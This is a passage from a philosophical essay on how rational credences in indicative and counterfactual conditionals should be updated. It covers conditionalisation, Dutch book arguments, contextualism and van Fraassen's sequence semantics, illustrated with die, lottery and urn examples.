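This debate concerns indicative conditionals. Judy wants to know where she actually is, and she gives the antecedent a credence of 1/2. But you know that you didn't flip the coin, so your credence in A is 0. You therefore have no credence in C given A to update, and you can't apply Adams conditionalisation or the divergence measures directly to the flip.

You have to interpret a message about odds before you can update on it. Suppose someone tells you that if you had flipped Bradley's coin, the odds would have been 3 to 1 on heads. She can't be reporting the chance, because none of the three coins has a 3/4 chance of landing heads. If she means that she is 75% confident in the counterfactual, and you adopt her confidence, you can use Jeffrey's rule. Given that the coin would have landed heads, your credences in two-headed, fair and two-tailed are 2/3,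 1/3 and 0. Given that it wouldn't have, they are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Weighting these by 3/4 and 1/4 gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The expected chance of heads is then 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, which is less than your credence of 3/4 in the counterfactual. So Skyrms's Thesis can fail even when you don't become certain of any counterfactual.

Someone who wants to keep the thesis could require the expected chance to be 3/4 and then minimise the inverse divergence, which would give credences of about 0.637, 0.226 and 0.137. So Eva and colleagues' method works here, but the answer depends on whether you take the message to be about the counterfactual or about the average chance.

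The dispute over the antecedent is easier to settle for counterfactuals. If you don't yet know whether A happened, centering gives

P(A | A □→ C) = P(A & C) / P(A □→ C) = P(A) · P(C | A) / P(A □→ C).

In the example of Jim and his ostrich futures, your credence was 0.1 that he would invest, 0.2 that he would profit if he invested, and 0.09 that he would both invest and profit. If the oracle tells you that he would profit if he invested, your credence that he will invest should rise to 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45. This is because Jim is good at spotting a sound market, and you have learned that the market is sound.

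In the match example, suppose your credence in rain is 0.3. Your credence that the organisers have a policy of cancelling in the rain is 0.2, and you think whether they have this policy is independent of whether it rains. Your credence in a cancellation given rain is then 0.2, the same as your credence that they would cancel if it rained. Learning that they would cancel if it rained leaves your credence in rain at 0.3, as Günther and Trpin think it should. You don't need a separate constraint on your credence in the antecedent, because your existing credences already determine how much it should change.

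## Cases where conditionalising seems to give the wrong answer

Most of the cases philosophers bring against conditionalisation involve much more ordinary evidence than an oracle's testimony. You learn, for example, that a die landed on an even number, and your credence in a conditional seems to change by more than the rule allows.

### The die case

Someone has rolled a fair six-sided die, and you haven't seen the result. The low numbers are 1, 2 and 3. They are equally likely, so your credence should be 1/3 that if the die landed low, it landed on 2. You then learn only that the die landed on an even number. Since 2 is the only low even number, it seems you should now be certain that if the die landed low, it landed on 2.

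Ciardelli and Ommundsen (2022), in *Probabilities of conditionals*, use this case to argue that credences in such indicatives don't obey the standard laws of probability. McNamara and Zhang (2024), in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, use it to question conditionalisation. The rule can't take you from 1/3 to 1, because "the die landed even, and if it landed low, it landed on 2" can't be more probable than the conditional alone. Therefore

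P(Low → 2 | Even) = P(Even & (Low → 2)) / P(Even) ≤ (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

These credences also conflict with the law of total probability. If you had learned that the die landed odd, your credence in the conditional should apparently have dropped to 0. The average of 1 and 0, weighted by your credences in even and odd, is 1/2, but you started at 1/3.

*Day 4* (Fusco and Mandelkern 2024) presents a similar case from Simon Goldstein and Paolo Santorio. Your credence that a fair die will land on 6 if it doesn't land on 2 or 4 should be 1/4. If you then learn that the die will land even, this credence seems to become 1, although conditionalisation allows at most 1/2.

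Ciardelli and Ommundsen prove that the jump in credence can be as extreme as you like, even when you already expected the evidence. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, your credence that if the winning ticket is one of the first 100, it is ticket 1 should be 0.01. You then learn that the winner isn't any of tickets 2 to 100, which you were already 99% sure of. Ticket 1 is now the only one of the first 100 that could have won, so the conditional seems certain, but conditionalisation allows a credence of at most about 0.0101.

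### The counterfactual version

The antecedent of "if the die had landed low, it would have landed on 2" may be true, since you still don't know the result. By centering, the counterfactual is true if the die landed on 2 and false if it landed on 1 or 3. If it landed on 4, 5 or 6, you have to imagine a different result, and the answer depends on what you hold fixed.

Dorr discusses counterfactuals that hold fixed only the laws and the history up to a certain time. If that time is just before the roll, each low number is equally likely, so the counterfactual should have probability 1/3 whenever the die didn't land low. The middle column of the table uses this reading. The reading in the last column also holds fixed whether the die landed even or odd.

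| The die landed on | Holding fixed only history before the roll | Also holding fixed even or odd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Credence at the start** | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Credence after "even"** | 5/9 | 1 |
| **Credence after "odd"** | 1/9 | 0 |

On the reading that holds fixed only earlier history, conditionalising on "even" leaves 2, 4 and 6, each with a credence of 1/3. Your new credence in the counterfactual is

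1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

This looks right. If you then learned that the die landed on 4, you would have no reason to think that a low roll would have been a 2 rather than a 1 or a 3, so your credence should be 1/3. The same is true of 6. You would be certain only if you learned that the die landed on 2, and you can't yet rule out 4 or 6.

Suppose you know that the winner of a fair 10,000-ticket lottery isn't any of tickets 2 to 100. Conditionalising gives a credence of 100/9,901, or about 0.0101, that if the winner had been one of the first 100 tickets, it would have been ticket 1. That seems correct, because the actual winner is almost certainly a ticket above 100, which is no evidence about which of the first 100 would have won instead. The same credence seems wrong for the indicative claim that if the winner is one of the first 100 tickets, it is ticket 1.

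The figure of 5/9 assumes that the counterfactual is equally probable whether the die landed on 4, 5 or 6. A starting credence of 1/3 requires only that its probability average 1/3 over those three results. If it were certainly false when the die landed on 5, and had probability 1/2 when the die landed on 4 or 6, your credence after learning "even" would be 2/3, the highest value that conditionalisation allows. But nothing in the case suggests that a roll of 4 favours 2 over the other low numbers more than a roll of 5 does.

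You could also reject centering. If you always go back to a time before the roll, in line with Fernandes's proposal, the answer is 1/3 whatever the result, even if the die landed on 2, and learning that the result was even changes nothing. That seems wrong if someone said before the roll that a low result would be a 2, and the die then landed on 2.

Skyrms's Thesis also gives 1/3 after "even", since the chance of a 2 given a low roll was 1/3 all along. With centering, the possibility that the die landed on 2 already contributes 1/3 to your credence, so, oddly, you would have to be certain that the counterfactual is false if the die landed on 4 or 6. Yet if you learned that it landed on 4 or 6, the thesis would again give 1/3.

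Schultheis's replacement for the thesis doesn't give 5/9 directly either. It gives 1/3 if you don't hold evenness fixed and 1 if you do. Her Independence condition rules out not holding evenness fixed, because learning "even" changes your credence. The difficulty seems to arise because you don't know whether the antecedent is true. You can avoid it by considering each possible result separately, as in the table, and averaging.

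When you do hold evenness fixed, the counterfactual is certain after you learn "even". But then your starting credence should have been 1/2, because the counterfactual would be true for every even result and false for every odd one. Conditionalising correctly takes you from 1/2 to 1. You get a jump from 1/3 to 1 only if you take the starting credence from one column of the table and the final credence from the other.

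### An action not taken

The same distinction affects choices. Nora is on a game show with six numbered doors and a prize behind door 2. She rolls a die to decide which door to open, gets a 4, and finds nothing. How confident should she be that she would have won if she had opened a low-numbered door?

Nora's credence that she would have won if she had opened a low door should be 1/3. Her number was even because of the die roll, and opening a low door would have required a different roll, which could have been a 1, 2 or 3. She might mistakenly reason that she would have won because she opened an even-numbered door and the only low even number is 2. A friend who knows only that she opened an even-numbered door should have a credence of 5/9, because for all the friend knows, she opened door 2 and won.

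Suppose instead that Nora first tossed a coin to choose between the even and odd doors. She got the even doors, then picked door 4 at random from 2, 4 and 6. If she had opened a low door, it would have been door 2, so she should be certain that she would have won. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow takes the relevant readings of "had you chosen differently" to hold fixed whatever is causally independent of your choice. Nora's choice of door didn't affect the earlier coin toss, so she should hold the toss fixed.

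Every door had a probability of 1/6 under both procedures, so before hearing any news, the friend's credence that Nora opened door 2, given that she opened a low door, is 1/3 in both cases. But the friend's starting credence that she would have opened door 2 had she opened a low door is 1/3 if she rolled a die and 1/2 if she tossed the coin first. Once the friend learns that she opened an even door, that credence should rise to 5/9 in the die case and 1 in the coin case. Conditionalisation gives the right answer each time, provided that the friend knows how she chose.

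### Published cases for indicatives and counterfactuals

McNamara says the published cases against conditionalisation are about indicative conditionals, citing Goldstein and Santorio, Ciardelli and Ommundsen, and Fusco. Justin Khoo has discussed similar cases, also about indicatives. Ciardelli and Ommundsen limit their account to what they call epistemic conditionals, and note that philosophers usually model the supposition behind subjunctive conditionals by imaging or interventions in a causal network.

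The results about counterfactuals proper are different. The proofs by Schultheis and Santorio are general, and neither starts from a case where someone learns an ordinary fact and conditionalising on it gives an obviously wrong credence. Santorio's 2025 article and Schulz's principle about counterfactual chance concern rules for setting credences, and the collapse result that Fusco discusses relies on conditionalisation.

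There doesn't seem to be a published case, including in work from 2025 and 2026, where conditionalising seems to give the wrong answer for counterfactuals, as it does for indicatives in the die case. Ciardelli and Ommundsen suggest that counterfactuals might have similar problems, since Edgington has argued that they aren't true or false and several triviality proofs apply to them. But one can answer those proofs by giving up a premise other than conditionalisation.

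In the blog post *Conditional chance and rational credence*, Schwarz shows that if you defer completely to each candidate for the true chance function, no candidate can come from another by conditionalising. Assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction even without any premises about conditionals, and he suspected that the triviality proofs then available for counterfactuals had a version of this problem. Santorio's proof doesn't involve chance, so it seems to escape the objection.

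### Three bets that lose a dollar

The intuitive credences in the original die case appear to expose you to a Dutch book, a set of bets that you find acceptable individually but that together lose you money whatever happens. David Lewis argued that anyone who plans to update other than by conditionalising is open to one.

McNamara and Zhang apply his argument to the die. A $30 bet on a claim pays $30 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Assume that you will buy a bet for anything up to its stake multiplied by your credence, and sell it for that amount or more. The bookmaker then arranges the following bets:

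- Bet 1: you buy a $25 bet on Even for $11. Your credence is 1/2, so the bet is worth $12.50 to you.
- Bet 2: you sell a $30 bet on "Even & (Low → 2)" for $10. Your credence in this can't exceed 1/3, so the bet is worth at most $10.
- Bet 3: if the die landed even, you buy a $30 bet on Low → 2 for $25. By then you are certain of the conditional, so the bet is worth $30.

| | Even, and Low → 2 is true | Even, and Low → 2 is false | Odd |
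|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +14 | +14 | −11 |
| Bet 2 | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Bet 3 | +5 | −25 | not offered |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

If you valued Bet 2 at more than $10 to avoid selling it at that price, you would be more confident in "Even & (Low → 2)" than in "Low → 2" itself. The bookmaker could then sell you Bet 2 at your higher price, buy a $30 bet on "Low → 2" from you for $10, and make a sure profit without waiting for any news.

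Lewis's argument is general. Let c be your present credences, A the evidence you may get, and B any claim. Suppose c(B | A) = p, but you plan to have a higher credence, q, in B if you learn A. The bookmaker sells you a bet that pays q dollars if A is true, for q · c(A). She also buys a $1 bet on "A & B" from you for p · c(A). If A turns out true, your winnings of q dollars pay for a $1 bet on B. If B is true as well, that bet brings in a dollar, which you owe on the bet you sold. In every case you lose

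(q − p) · c(A).

If q is lower than p, the bookmaker reverses each transaction. In the die case, the $25 price of Bet 3 corresponds to q = 5/6, and p is at most 2/3. With a $30 stake and p = 2/3, the formula gives a loss of $2.50. She charges $1.50 less than the fair price for Bet 1, which reduces your loss to $1.

### The assumption about betting plans

Lewis's argument compares two ways of making the same commitment. You plan to buy Bet 3 if you learn that the die landed even, which will gain you $5 or lose you $25. You could instead buy a $30 bet on "Even & (Low → 2)" now and sell a $25 bet on Even, each for $12.50. If the die landed odd, you break even. If it landed even, you gain $5 if the conditional is true and lose $25 if it is false. You would reject this pair, because the bet on "Even & (Low → 2)" is worth at most $10 to you. So on Lewis's view, you hold contradictory opinions about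 the value of a single transaction.

McNamara and Zhang deny that you have to see it as a single transaction. They ask whether you should be certain, before any news, that if the bookmaker offers you Bet 3, you will win it. She offers it exactly when the die landed even, and you win exactly when Low → 2 is true. So you should be certain of winning if you should be certain that if the die landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2, and that does seem certain. If so, you don't think your plan could lose $25, although the pair of bets could. In the column where the die landed even and Low → 2 is false, you would expect Bet 3 to win $5 instead of losing $25, so your total would be 14 + 10 + 5 = $29.

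They propose to value a plan to bet on B if A is true as you would value a bet on the conditional A → B that goes ahead only if A is true. This leads to a rule that they call conditional conditionalisation:

c_A(B) = c(A → B | A) = c(A & (A → B)) / c(A),

where c_A is your credence after you learn exactly A, and c(A) is above 0. Because you are certain of Even → (Low → 2), the rule gives 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1, as your new credence in Low → 2.

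They prove that an agent who values betting plans in this way, and who isn't open to a Dutch book at any single time, avoids Dutch books over time if and only if she updates by conditional conditionalisation.

The rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation whenever

c(A & (A → B)) = c(A & B).

Most theories of conditionals imply this when A and B don't contain conditionals, so the rule doesn't change ordinary learning. Theories with a suitable centering principle imply it for every B. If A and A → B are instead probabilistically independent, your new credence in B equals your old credence in A → B. McNamara and Zhang point out that in that case their theorem yields an earlier Dutch book result by Vann McGee.

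B can also be a counterfactual. The indicative case was a problem for Lewis because the corresponding conditional was certain. But it isn't certain that if the die landed even, then if it had landed low, it would have landed on 2, because it may have landed on 4. If you hold fixed only history before the roll, your credence in the whole conditional should be 5/9 by the earlier reasoning. With centering, the rule also gives 5/9 as your new credence in the counterfactual.

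### What a defender of Lewis can answer

Someone who accepts Lewis's argument can object that you collect the $29 only if the bookmaker counts Low → 2 as false when she settles Bet 2 and as true when she settles Bet 3. If the conditional makes a single claim, which is true or false once the die has landed, she can't do both. McNamara and Zhang can reply that the objection assumes a view of conditionals that the intuitive credences call into question.

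Fusco (2022), in *Dutch-booking indicative conditionals*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining Goldstein and Santorio's proposal for updating without conditionalisation. She finds that the official version, on which a conditional keeps its meaning when your information changes, is open to a Dutch book, but a competing theory, on which the meaning changes with the context, is not. A defender of Lewis can therefore say that his argument holds for claims whose meaning stays the same while you learn about them.

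Lewis's theorem assumes that the evidence is true. It still covers the die example, since the bookmaker offers Bet 3 only if the die landed even. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends the result to agents who may become certain of something false.

More generally, Dutch book arguments about plans over time may prove too much, because they also support Reflection, the principle that you should now defer to your future credences. Reflection has well-known counterexamples, and *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects one prominent test for deciding which of these arguments to trust. So avoiding a sure loss is some evidence for a rule, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

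### Settling a bet on a counterfactual

A bet on what would have happened if a die had landed low needs a rule for what it pays when the die lands high, since no one can observe the low roll. *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals* (Zhang 2024) shows that different rules support different credences. The paper allows a $1 bet to pay any amount from $0 to $1. When there are finitely many ways for the bets to pay, you avoid a Dutch book exactly when your credence in each claim is a weighted average of what a $1 bet on it would pay in each of those ways, using the same weights for every claim.

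One possible rule refunds a bet on a conditional A → B when A is false, by paying an amount equal to your credence in the conditional. Then

c(A → B) = c(A & B) + c(not-A) · c(A → B),

so c(A) · c(A → B) = c(A & B). This is Stalnaker's Thesis.

The bookmaker could instead settle bets on the counterfactual according to the chance. If the die lands high, a $30 bet on "if it had landed low, it would have landed on 2" pays $10. If paying a fraction seems artificial, she can keep rolling the die until it lands low and pay $30 only if that roll is a 2. Before the extra rolls, this is also worth $10.

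The table compares the two rules for these bets. The refund column uses the indicative, and the chance column uses the counterfactual. When the die lands on 4 or 6, Bet 2 nets $0 under either rule, because you either refund the $10 or pay out $10 as the chance value.

| The die landed on | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3, refund | Bet 3, chance | Total, refund | Total, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
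| 2 | +14 | −20 | +5 | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 or 6 | +14 | 0 | 0 | −15 | +14 | −1 |
| 1, 3 or 5 | −11 | +10 | not offered | not offered | −1 | −1 |

With refunds, you gain $14 if the die lands on 4 or 6, so there is no sure loss, and the bets are worth $4 to you on average. When the bookmaker pays by chance, you are again sure to lose $1. You avoid this loss if your credence in the counterfactual is 5/9 after you learn "even", because Bet 3 is then worth only about $16.67 to you and you would refuse to pay $25 for it.

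This supports Lewis's argument for counterfactuals, as long as the payment for each result stays the same before and after you learn something. It doesn't independently show that 1/3 of the $30 is the right amount to pay when the die lands high. A bookmaker who held evenness fixed would pay the full $30 for a 4 or a 6 and nothing for a 5. Your starting credence would then be 1/2, and you would refuse to sell Bet 2 for $10 because it would be worth $15.

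Zhang also describes a rule that holds some facts fixed. A fair coin selects one of two urns. One has eight red balls and two blue ones, all plain, and the other has two red balls and eight blue ones, all spotted. Someone draws a ball from the selected urn, and you bet that if it is red, it is spotted. If the bookmaker refunds your bet when the ball is blue, your credence should be 1/5, because only two of the ten red balls are spotted. If she instead pays in full for a blue ball from the spotted urn and nothing for one from the plain urn, your credence should be 1/2. She is then holding fixed which urn the ball came from, just as Nora should hold fixed the result of the coin toss that sent her to the even doors.

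Refunding the bet is no use once you know that you didn't take the action, because the bookmaker would return every stake and any price would be as good as any other. She has to settle the bet on facts that the action wouldn't have changed, such as what the laboratory finds in Alice's mushrooms. If those facts leave the outcome open, she has to settle it on the chance of that outcome. On Edgington's view, the counterfactual was neither true nor false, so these payments don't show whether it was true. Hajek argues that giving counterfactuals probabilities but no truth values causes several problems. The bookmaker can still name a payment for every possible result, which is enough for her to make money from someone whose prices are inconsistent.

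## Explanations of the failures

Credences in conditionals conflict with the standard rules in at least two cases. When you learn that a die landed even, you seem to become certain that if it landed low, it landed on 2, but conditionalising allows a credence of at most 2/3. When an oracle tells you that an unflipped coin would have landed heads, conditionalising makes you certain that it would have, but the expected chance of heads is only 5/6.

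Philosophers explain these failures in three main ways. Some say that a conditional expresses a different claim after you learn something. Others say that it never expresses a claim that can be true or false. A third group says that it does express such a claim, but the usual list of possibilities is too coarse to represent that claim.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen identify three assumptions that conflict in the die case. Stalnaker's Thesis equates your credence in A → C with your credence in C given A. Import-Export says that "if A, then if B, C" is as probable as "if A and B, C". The third assumption is that conditionals obey the standard laws of probability. Import-Export makes it certain that if the die landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2. Some philosophers avoid the conflict by rejecting Import-Export, and others by restricting Stalnaker's Thesis to simple conditionals. Ciardelli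 and Ommundsen reply that Import-Export and Stalnaker's Thesis give the intuitive credence throughout the die case, and that only the limit of 2/3 set by the laws of probability gives a wrong one.

### A change in what the sentence says

In a story by Allan Gibbard, Sly Pete is playing poker against Mr Stone and must call or fold. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled its contents to Pete. Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is weaker. Everyone then has to leave the room. Zack sends you the note "If Pete called, he won", because Pete would call only with a winning hand. Jack sends you the note "If Pete called, he lost". You trust both notes, though you don't know who wrote which, and conclude that Pete folded.

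Both notes seem true, but no single person could sensibly have written both. Schultheis uses the story to support contextualism, the view that the claim an indicative expresses depends on a body of information, usually what the speaker knows. Contextualists can then tie credences to conditionals one context at a time. If P_c gives the credences in context c, and A →_c C is the claim that the conditional expresses there,

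P_c(A →_c C) = P_c(C | A).

*Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) builds on earlier work by Bas van Fraassen to state a principle of this kind precisely and show that it is consistent with a standard possible-worlds theory. The principle avoids Lewis's triviality proof because it does not constrain your credence in what a conditional expresses in someone else's context, or in your own context at another time.

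In the die case, "if it landed low, it landed on 2" therefore expresses two different claims. Before you learn that the die landed even, it expresses a claim with probability 1/3. Afterwards, it expresses a claim about the low results that are still possible, and 2 is the only one. This second claim is true whenever the die landed even, so your credence in it was at least 1/2 before you learned the result was even. Conditionalising raises that credence to 1. It also raises your credence in the first claim, but to no more than 2/3. Your credence seems to jump from 1/3 to 1 only if you compare your old credence in the first claim with your new credence in the second.

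Schultheis extends this account to counterfactuals. On her theory, an indicative depends on everything you know, while a counterfactual depends only on the part you hold fixed. Call the set of worlds compatible with that part E. If the antecedent is true at some world in E, then from any world in E, you check the consequent at a world in E where the antecedent is true.

She supports the comparison with a basketball example. Before the Lakers play the Clippers, you are confident that if the Lakers win, they will win the championship. They lose, and you are now just as confident that if they had won, they would have won the championship. On Schultheis's theory, your credence stays the same because the two sentences can express the same claim. She also discusses the remark "If John had attended too, I would have seen him." The word "too" makes sense only if someone else attended, so the speaker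 must be holding fixed the fact that, say, Mary was at the party.

In the case of the oracle's coin, you hold more fixed once the oracle has spoken, so the relevant chance of heads rises to 1. That matches your credence, as Schultheis's Conditional Principal Principle requires. The expected chance of 5/6 is based only on the information you held fixed before she spoke, so it doesn't have to match your credence now.

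The main objection is that you seem to change your mind about a single claim. Suppose you overhear a friend guess that if the die landed low, it landed on 2, and you leave before anyone reveals the result. Ciardelli and Ommundsen point out that if you are asked how likely it is that she was right, the natural answer is 1/3, but if you are asked how likely it is given that the die landed even, the natural answer is 1. Both questions are about what she said. If she expressed an ordinary claim and the first answer is 1/3, the second can't be above 2/3. A contextualist could reply that your assumption that the die landed even changes which claim she expressed, but then hearers who make different assumptions would each give her a different claim. Ciardelli and Ommundsen admit that they can't refute this kind of relativism, though they find it implausible.

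In another of their examples, three women each draw a marble from an urn containing one red, one blue and one yellow. Each sees only her own. Carla has the yellow one, and an onlooker says, "If Carla didn't draw yellow, she drew blue." The woman with the red marble should accept this, and the woman with the blue marble should reject it. Differences between speakers can't explain the disagreement, because there is only one speaker. Nor could the women rightly disagree in this way about an ordinary claim, because it would have to be true in every world that the first woman leaves open and false in every world that the second leaves open, and both leave open the actual world.

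These objections seem weaker for counterfactuals. If your friend says that a low roll would have been a 2, you can ask what she was holding fixed, and the answer doesn't depend on what you learn later. The story of Sly Pete also gives less support to contextualism in counterfactual form, because it doesn't produce the same stand-off between Zack and Jack. Pete's decision didn't affect the cards, so if you hold them fixed, he would have lost if he had called, whatever Zack knew.

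### No claim that is true or false

Edgington explains the marble case without supposing that anyone expresses a true or false claim. She holds that to believe a conditional is to believe its consequent under the supposition of its antecedent. She gives a similar example in which X, Y or Z committed a crime. You learn that Z didn't do it, so you accept "if X didn't do it, Y did". Someone else learns that Y didn't do it, so they accept "if X didn't do it, Z did". Neither of you has made a mistake, and if you pool your information, you will both know that X did it.

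A comparison with the word "most" shows why she denies that these beliefs are about ordinary claims. "Most low results are 2s" is about a proportion of the low results, and you can't in general rewrite such a statement as one about what most results overall are like. Likewise, your credence in C on the supposition of A is the share of A-worlds where C holds, and no single claim always holds in that same share of all worlds.

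The two kinds of share behave differently in the die example. Learning "even" removes half of the six equally likely results, so the share of results in which a claim is true can at most double, and can't go from 1/3 to more than 2/3. But the share of low results that are 2s goes from 1/3 to 1. The ordinary claim that the die landed high or on 2 also becomes certain when you learn "even", but its probability was 2/3 to begin with, which is twice the right credence in the conditional.

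Ciardelli and Ommundsen turn this idea into a rule. Credences belong first to ordinary claims, and they change by conditionalisation when you learn or suppose something. To find your credence in an indicative, you suppose its antecedent and then look at your credence in its consequent. If you have also learned B, you use both:

P(A → C | B) = P(C | A & B).

After "even", this gives 1 for "if it landed low, it landed on 2" and 1/2 for "if it landed high, it landed on 6". After "odd", it gives 0 for the first conditional. An earlier theory by Vann McGee, which applies the ratio formula to conditionals, gives the two conditionals 5/9 and 4/9 respectively after "even". Ciardelli and Ommundsen keep the normal way of conditionalising on evidence, but reject the assumption that a sentence containing a conditional must have the probability of some ordinary claim.

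They use the rule to explain why people find some conditionals puzzling. Suppose you drew a ticket at random from one of two boxes, but you don't know which. Each box has 100 tickets. In the first, 90 tickets are red and 81 of those have a dot. In the second, 10 are red and 1 of those has a dot. How likely is it that if you drew a red ticket, it had a dot? They say the answer is 0.82, because 82 of the 100 red tickets have dots. Averaging the proportions for the two boxes gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which they say misapplies the law of total probability to a conditional.

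For the counterfactual, though, your credence that a red ticket would have had a dot should be 0.5 if drawing one wouldn't have changed which box you drew from. So the calculation Ciardelli and Ommundsen call a fallacy for the indicative gives the right answer for the counterfactual. Their rule doesn't conflict with this, because they note that counterfactuals usually involve a different kind of supposition, such as imaging. Imaging also gives 5/9 for the counterfactual version of the die case, so you can reach that figure even if you think the counterfactual is neither true nor false.

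Philosophers disagree about whether to extend the non-propositional view to counterfactuals. Jonathan Bennett accepted it for indicatives but thought the arguments for it failed for counterfactuals. For instance, if you are certain that A or B happened but not that A did, you should be certain that if A didn't happen, B did. It doesn't follow that if A hadn't happened, B would have, as the Kennedy example shows. Edgington replies that Bennett used the wrong credences, because a counterfactual usually concerns how things looked at an earlier time. If it was certain beforehand that A or B would happen, but not that A would, then B would have happened if A hadn't. William Lycan agrees with Edgington that the two kinds of conditional are closely linked, but he thinks it obvious that counterfactuals have truth conditions, and concludes that indicatives do too.

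The oracle is a harder problem for Edgington's view, because on that view there is nothing for her to know about how an unflipped fair coin would have landed. You can still conditionalise on her saying "it would have landed heads". If she says this only when heads was certain, you should conclude that the coin is two-headed. If she is equally likely to say "heads" or "tails" about a fair coin, your credence should be 2/3 that the coin is two-headed, but only 5/6 that it would have landed heads. Either way, your credence in the counterfactual equals the expected chance, so Skyrms's Thesis still holds, and you can't be certain of heads while thinking that the coin may have been fair.

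### Learning "might" and learning chances

Conditionals aren't the only sentences that cause trouble for conditionalisation. Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, derive a similar problem for "must". If you are certain that a house is empty, it seems you should be certain that it must be empty. Suppose that "must" claims also obey the standard rules, and let A be the claim that the house is empty. Then

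P(must A) ≥ P(A & must A) = P(A) · P(must A | A) = P(A).

So you should be at least as confident that the house must be empty as you are that it is empty. But a burglar who has watched it for hours can be highly confident that it is empty and still doubt that it must be. This supports the idea that the problem comes from a wider class of sentences that don't state ordinary facts.

Fusco applies the idea to counterfactuals about chance, such as "if Mary shot, her chance of hitting would be 0.9", which she compares to "might" claims. When you accept that it might be raining, your credence that it is raining should be above 0. Conditionalisation can't guarantee this, because if you have already ruled out rain, learning another claim can't raise your credence in rain from 0. Fusco suggests that "might" places a direct requirement on your credences. A counterfactual about chance could do the same.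 If you are certain that doing A would give C a chance of x, and you then do A, your credence in C should be x, even where conditionalisation gives a different value.

She also states a version for people who are unsure of the chances:

new credence in C = Σ x · P(A □→ the chance of C is x).

Here P gives your credences before you act. After Mary shoots, this rule would leave her credence that she hits at 0.74, whereas conditionalisation lowers it to 0.26 because shooting is strong evidence that she has the lesion. The lesion is an ordinary fact, and nothing about "might" explains why she should ignore evidence of it. If she takes that evidence into account, 0.74 no longer matches the chances she expects. Fusco only sketches her proposal, and it seems more plausible when the agent already knows the chances than when her act gives her evidence about them.

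Her rule covers counterfactuals whose consequents state chances. For example, if the oracle said that a flip would have had a 1/2 chance of heads, you could accept this by becoming certain that the coin is fair. But the rule doesn't determine what to do when the oracle simply says "heads".

### Conditionals inside larger sentences

Conditionals often appear inside other sentences, as in "If Alice would have died if she had eaten the mushrooms, then Boris saved her life." Standard theories treat "and", "or" and "if" as combining claims that are true or false, so anyone who denies that conditionals are true or false needs another account of these words. Ciardelli and Ommundsen reply that we need one anyway for other sentences. Questions aren't true or false either, but "and" can join them, as in "Where are you going, and when will you come back?"

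Ciardelli and Ommundsen also argue that the standard account of "and" gives wrong answers for conditionals. Consider "if the die landed even, it landed on 2, and if it landed odd, it landed on 1 or 3". This seems to mean that the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, so its probability should be 1/2. But the first half has a probability of only 1/3, and in standard probability theory "X and Y" can never be more probable than X. They conclude that "and" can join two claims about different parts of the possibilities into one claim about all of them. They don't give a complete theory of how this works, and they know of none for their type of account that gives the right probabilities.

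People also seem to learn conditionals the way they learn facts, from books or experts. A doctor learns that if a patient had liver trouble, the blood test would be abnormal, and infers from a normal test that the liver is healthy. On Edgington's view, the doctor has learned how likely an abnormal test is on the supposition of liver trouble, which is enough for the inference. This reply works well when a conditional states a likelihood or a standing fact, but less well for the oracle, whose statement makes sense only if there is something further to know.

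### Possibilities that are too coarse

If you think the oracle could know such a thing, you need possibilities that differ in what would have happened. Suppose three worlds, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are equally likely. You should have credence 1/2 that if w₁ or w₂ is actual, it is w₂. But any claim that is either true or false at each of the three worlds has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Van Fraassen's solution, which McNamara adopts, is to replace single worlds with sequences of worlds. The first world in a sequence determines all the ordinary facts. A conditional is true if the first world in the sequence where its antecedent holds is also a world where its consequent holds. Three worlds have six possible orders:

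| Sequence | Credence | "If w₁ or w₂, then w₂" |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 1/6 | false |
| w₁, w₃, w₂ | 1/6 | false |
| w₂, w₁, w₃ | 1/6 | true |
| w₂, w₃, w₁ | 1/6 | true |
| w₃, w₁, w₂ | 1/6 | false |
| w₃, w₂, w₁ | 1/6 | true |

The conditional is true in three of the six sequences, so its probability is 1/2. If you learn that w₃ is actual, only the last two sequences remain. The conditional is true in one of them, so your credence stays at 1/2, even though you are now certain that its antecedent is false.

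When the worlds aren't equally likely, you calculate the credence in a sequence as if you were drawing the worlds from an urn without putting any back. If the three worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sequence w₃, w₂, w₁ has probability 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.075. The conditional is true in that sequence and in the two that start with w₂, so its probability is 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.375. This equals 0.3 / 0.8, your credence in w₂ given w₁ or w₂. Stalnaker's Thesis therefore holds for simple conditionals, even though each expresses a definite claim.

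You can also conditionalise on the conditional. If you start with equal credences, learning it leaves only the three sequences marked "true". You then have credence 2/3 in w₂ and 1/3 in w₃, so your credence that the conditional's antecedent is false hasn't changed.

The die has six possible results and therefore 720 sequences, with 120 starting from each result. "If it landed low, it landed on 2" is true when 2 comes before both 1 and 3, which happens in 240 of them, or 1/3. Learning "even" leaves the 360 sequences that start with 2, 4 or 6. The conditional is true in all 120 that start with 2, in 40 that start with 4 and in 40 that start with 6. Conditionalising therefore gives

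(120 + 40 + 40) / 360 = 5/9.

This is the right credence in the counterfactual when you hold fixed only the history before the roll. But most people would be certain of the indicative, so the finer possibilities alone don't explain the whole failure. You can combine them with contextualism and build new sequences out of 2, 4 and 6 after the news. Since 2 is the only low result left, the indicative is then true in every sequence.

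### Using sequences for counterfactuals

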